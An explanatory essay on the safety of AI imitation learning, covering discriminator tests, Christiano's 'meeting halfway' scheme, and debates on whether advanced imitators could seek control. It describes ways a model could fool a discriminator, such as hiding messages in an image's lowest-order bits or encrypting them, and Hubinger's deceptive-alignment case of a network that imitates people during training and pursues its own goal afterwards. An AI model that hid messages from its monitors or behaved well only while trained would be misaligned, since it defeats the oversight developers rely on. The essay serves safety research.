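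A badly written objective could reward harmful ways of improving the prediction of what a person would have done, such as operating on the person's brain to find out. Imitation may also be a roundabout way to get difficult work done. To copy an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

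Training against a discriminator has a different weakness. If the discriminator can assess grammar but not content, the system learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

#### Hidden messages

Even a very capable discriminator can miss some differences. Arbital gives the example of people who always produce photos of cat drawings, and an imitator whose photos also contain hidden messages. The messages can be stored in a photo's lowest-order bits, which look like random noise and can be changed with no visible difference. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel photo with three colour values per pixel has 3 million of these bits, enough for 375,000 characters of text.

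Taylor and colleagues describe a similar case in which the imitator encrypts the message with a third party's public key. Without the matching private key, the discriminator has no practical way to distinguish the encrypted message from noise, even if it is more intelligent than the imitator. They consider this case less plausible than some others, but it shows that a harmful change can be much easier to make than to detect.

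Letting the discriminator inspect the imitator's internal calculations might expose the message, but a commenter on *A possible training procedure for human imitators* notes that the discriminator could then trivially tell which output came from the imitator, so the imitator could never win.

#### Copied answers

A model can also pass a discriminator test by copying a person's existing work. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to write original novels and plagiarises one instead. It could reword the text just enough to defeat a text search, although a reader comparing the two books side by side would notice the copying. They raise this as a problem for people rating the system's work, but it also applies to discriminator tests, because a copied novel reads like human writing.

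An invoice model could pass in the same way by finding the most similar invoice in its records and copying the clerk's decision. This might be accurate and harmless on routine invoices, but passing would mostly show that the test invoices resembled the stored ones. It would be little evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar invoice.

One proposed remedy is for the system to submit a report with each piece of work, such as a list of the books a story draws on. Developers would have to reward honest reports, even those that exposed plagiarism. Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone knows what the report should contain in general, because a form designed to reveal copying might not reveal a hidden message or another unforeseen problem.

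#### Predicting the answer instead

Hidden messages are much less of a problem if training scores the model on the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, because adding a message would take probability away from ordinary answers and worsen the score. Arbital calls this retrodiction. But predicting an answer can take far more computation than writing a convincing one, as with the list that begins "8051, 83, 97".

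*A possible training procedure for human imitators* suggests making the task easier by having the model first generate auxiliary data and then turn it into text. For the list of primes, the auxiliary data would be the two factors. The model picks 83 and 97, multiplies them and writes the line. To score the model on a human's line, the training code takes the factors from the end of the line and calculates how likely the model was to pick them.

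This works only if training can recover the auxiliary data from the finished text. It would fail, for example, if the person had written only the product of two very large primes. Taylor and colleagues describe the same restriction for variational autoencoders, which work in roughly this way. These models can efficiently imitate only "reversible" procedures, and it is unclear how much human work is reversible.

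### When the model can't do what the person does

These methods all assume that the model could produce the person's behaviour if training went well. *Against mimicry* considers what happens when it can't. A person stacks some blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

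The robot can therefore match the person only by failing. The table compares three policies by the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, the accuracy of the best possible judge, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence that GAIL minimises. All values are calculated from Christiano's example.

| How often the robot fails | Match rate | Best judge's accuracy | Divergence (lower is better) |
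|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.69 |
| 5%, like the person | 0.25% | 97.5% | 0.66 |
| 100% | 5% | 97.5% | 0.59 |

The robot that always fails has the best match rate and the lowest divergence, and it is tied for hardest to detect. The robot that always succeeds comes last on every measure, although it is the only one people would want to use. It stacks slowly and carefully, which the person never does.

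The same problem could make an office model unsafe. Suppose a clerk phones the supplier before paying 95% of large invoices and pays the other 5% without checking. A model with no phone could email the supplier instead, but this would never match what the clerk did. Paying without checking would match 5% of the time, so a model trained to maximise matches would learn to pay every large invoice without checking.

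Christiano concludes that training a system to imitate its user doesn't guarantee that it will do only what the user would do, and that users shouldn't want such a guarantee. Safety depends on how the system behaves when it can't meet its objective. The usual response to such failures is to have a person rate the system's attempts and train it to maximise the ratings. Christiano thinks this is sensible, but it brings back some of the score-maximising risks that imitation was supposed to avoid.

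### Meeting the model halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person work in a way the model can copy. The scheme involves Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI system being trained; and Eva, a discriminator. Arthur tries to pass as Hugh, as in ordinary adversarial training. In a new step, Hugh also tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

If Hugh stacks the blocks in three seconds, Eva can identify him by his speed, so he slows down to ten. Eva can then identify Arthur if he knocks the blocks over, because Hugh never does, so stacking them slowly becomes Arthur's best imitation.

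Running this game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so Christiano suggests letting Arthur take most actions unchecked and playing a round only occasionally.

1. Arthur chooses an action, and the system pauses before carrying it out.
2. Hugh studies the situation and how Eva tells the two of them apart, without seeing Arthur's action. He then chooses an acceptable action that Eva is likely to mistake for Arthur's.
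3. Eva guesses which action is whose. She scores 1 and Arthur scores −1 if she is right, and the scores are reversed if she is wrong.

Arthur doesn't know which actions will lead to a round, so he has to treat every action as if it might. The scheme doesn't reward Arthur for results in the outside world, and Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva can also treat a catastrophic action as a sign that Arthur chose it, because Hugh almost certainly wouldn't.

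#### Objections to the scheme

The scheme can teach Arthur only what he and Hugh can both do in a similar way. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur learns nothing, even though both can cross the room. More generally, training fails if Eva can divide the ways of doing a task into two groups, one that Hugh can't learn and one that Arthur can't. The trained system may therefore be much weaker than either of them. Christiano proposes further rounds of training to close the gap, but he is less certain that they would work here than in his related proposals.

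Accommodating the model can also make the work worse. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI can't. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human, and the AI may then learn to chase stars instead of scoring points it could have won. The scheme fixes this by having the human stop collecting stars, so the human loses whatever they were worth. In an office, the equivalent might be a clerk who stops phoning suppliers because the model can't.

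Hugh must also understand how Eva makes her decisions, which is difficult if she is a large neural network. He may need help from other AI systems, which would have to be safe too. Finally, the records no longer show how Hugh would normally work, so if Eva can't tell him from Arthur, Arthur resembles a person who is deliberately acting like an AI.

Christiano points out that researchers already do something similar when they choose tasks their systems can perform and demonstrate them in ways the systems can copy. The scheme makes that process explicit, which makes it easier to see where the process might fail.

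### Would an advanced imitator seek control?

The problems so far come from poor copies. Researchers also disagree about whether a very good imitator could cause human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that this is unlikely and reply to six arguments that it could happen.

Their own argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

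The records can't show what people would do with that much power, because nobody has had it. This objection affects only the second half of the argument, since a system would first have to seize control, and no demonstrator has done that. But the objection is stronger if people hand over the power themselves. A model that runs a large share of the world's payments would have to make decisions that no clerk ever faced, without having done anything unusual to get there.

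*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives other reasons to doubt that human behaviour limits what an imitator could do. The imitator learns from text by a huge number of people, not one. It can use search programs that work far faster than a person, and it could copy itself. People working together can share information only as fast as they can speak or write, but a group of AI systems may not have that limit.

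These points are strong evidence that an imitator could have abilities no person has, but weaker evidence that it would use them to take control. Ten thousand accurate copies of a clerk would presumably do the work of ten thousand clerks, unless something gave them a common aim that clerks don't have. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore depends on the model staying accurate in situations very different from those in the records, including ones created by the model's speed and the number of copies running.

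Some safety researchers have the opposite concern, that pure imitation won't be capable enough. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect an imitator to exceed the people it copies. The paper proposes having a model predict what people would write under conditions that have never existed, such as a world with more skilled researchers. That could produce better work and might be as safe, but nobody could compare the output with the people it is supposed to resemble.

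#### Krueger: learning to plan too well

In 2019, David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a model that copies human decisions well is likely to copy the planning behind them too, but probably not exactly. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to plan in the same way but without that limit. Gaining resources and power could be useful to such a model for almost any goal, even if the person would never seek them.

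Cohen and Hutter discuss a version of this argument in which training might produce a perfect planner because perfect planning is a simpler idea than human planning. They reply that the model has to fit all the records. People are lazy and make mistakes, and even their most careful work looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result. A model that planned like a person in most situations and perfectly in a few would be more complicated than one that always planned like a person.

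The strength of this reply depends on whether the records include situations where the two kinds of planner would act differently. Suppose they differ on 100 of a clerk's 10,000 records, and on those records the human-like planner gives her action a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited planner gives it 0.1. The difference in total log-likelihood is 100 × log 9, or about 220, so training would strongly favour the human-like planner. If the two agree on every record, the difference is zero, and neither the data nor a discriminator that tests the model on similar situations can rule out the unlimited planner.

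A network might also learn to plan in general before it learns the limits on human planning, and so be dangerous partway through training. Cohen and Hutter's reply covers advanced systems that have finished learning from their data, so it applies less well to this case. Krueger is unsure how much his argument matters. He accepts that small errors in copying a person may be harmless, and that developers could choose a type of model less likely to learn planning.

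Yudkowsky makes a related argument that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. A subroutine might work out which emails would get a factory built, but nothing happens until someone sends them. An AI agent with an email account does send emails, but it sends the model's final output, which training has fitted to what a person would send. This argument therefore also depends on how accurate the imitation is in new situations.

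#### Hubinger: copying people only during training

*Risks from learned optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a more troubling possibility, usually called deceptive alignment. A network might contain a planner that has its own goal and predicts that developers will change it if it behaves badly in training. The planner would then imitate people well until training ended and pursue its own goal afterwards. The argument was originally about reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation to answer it.

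Cohen and Hutter first reply that the planner would need two unusual beliefs, that its outputs affect how training changes it and that the world continues after each training step. A planner can predict the next human action without considering either. But a large text dataset will include descriptions of how developers train AI models, so a model trained on it may already have much of this knowledge. Cohen and Hutter could answer that knowing these facts is different from using them to choose an output, and that training to predict people doesn't reward using them.

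Their second reply is that the deceptive network needs one part to predict what a person would do and another, the planner, to determine whether the network does it. During training, the planner's output must always be "yes". A fixed "yes" would do the same job, so training should gradually convert the planner's part of the network to something more useful.

That might not happen quickly. If the planner always outputs "yes", small changes to its weights may barely affect the loss, and training could leave much of it intact. Cohen and Hutter admit that this reply isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design. The argument becomes more complicated if the same weights do both jobs.

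A better discriminator wouldn't help settle this dispute if it saw only outputs from training, because the deceptive network and an honest one would behave identically there. Researchers would need to examine the network's internals or find a test that the planner mistakes for real use.

### Imitators that also maximise a score

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that only imitate. They think advanced reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term pose a serious extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. The leading language models of 2026 have been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't show that they are safe.

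Developers often try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising a model for moving too far from its pretrained version during reinforcement learning. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this doesn't reliably control an advanced system. A good predictor is uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions that a trusted person would never take, and reinforcement learning can exploit this.

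The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which has the same form as the divergence in the earlier split of the loss. If the pretrained model gives a strange action a probability of 1 in 1,000, always taking that action adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the divergence. A large reward could outweigh the resulting penalty. The action may also lead to a situation so unfamiliar that the pretrained model spreads its probability over many actions, which reduces the penalty for the next strange action.

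*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests changing the rule to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This would replace the ordinary predictor with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, like the one in the 2021 paper. The combined system's safety would then depend on how often the imitator asks and whether somebody answers.

### What a passed test covers

Passing a discriminator test is evidence about the kinds of situations the testers sampled. If an invoice model behaves like the clerks on 1,000 routine invoices, that doesn't show what it would do if a supplier offered it a bribe. To find out, the team could offer the model and some clerks simulated bribes.

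Detecting rare harms takes large samples, even in familiar situations. If a model causes serious harm in one run out of 1,000 and otherwise behaves exactly like people who never do, the best possible judge is right 50.05% of the time. By the earlier formula, detecting this difference from the judge's overall accuracy would take nearly 8 million judgements. Counting harmful actions directly takes a far smaller sample. If 3,000 independent runs contain none, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% in situations like those tested. That limit might be low enough for a model that drafts reports, but not for one that makes large payments.

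The test also can't rule out harms that the judge is unable to detect. Someone who reads only the final report can't tell whether the model copied it from an old one, and someone who looks only at a picture won't find a message hidden in its lowest-order bits. The team should list the harms it is worried about and check that the judge can detect examples of each, for instance by planting some plagiarised reports in the test.

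Taylor and colleagues note that people are often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent and immoral, and an accurate model of them will often be the same. If clerks stole from one invoice in 10,000, a clerk who handled 5,000 invoices a year would steal once every two years on average. A perfect imitation that handled 5 million invoices a year would steal about 500 times a year.

Sampling at a low temperature would probably stop the thefts, but it would also remove any caution that only a minority of clerks show. Removing the thefts from the training records is better because it keeps the cautious decisions. The resulting model would imitate the clerks slightly less accurately but would be safer to use.
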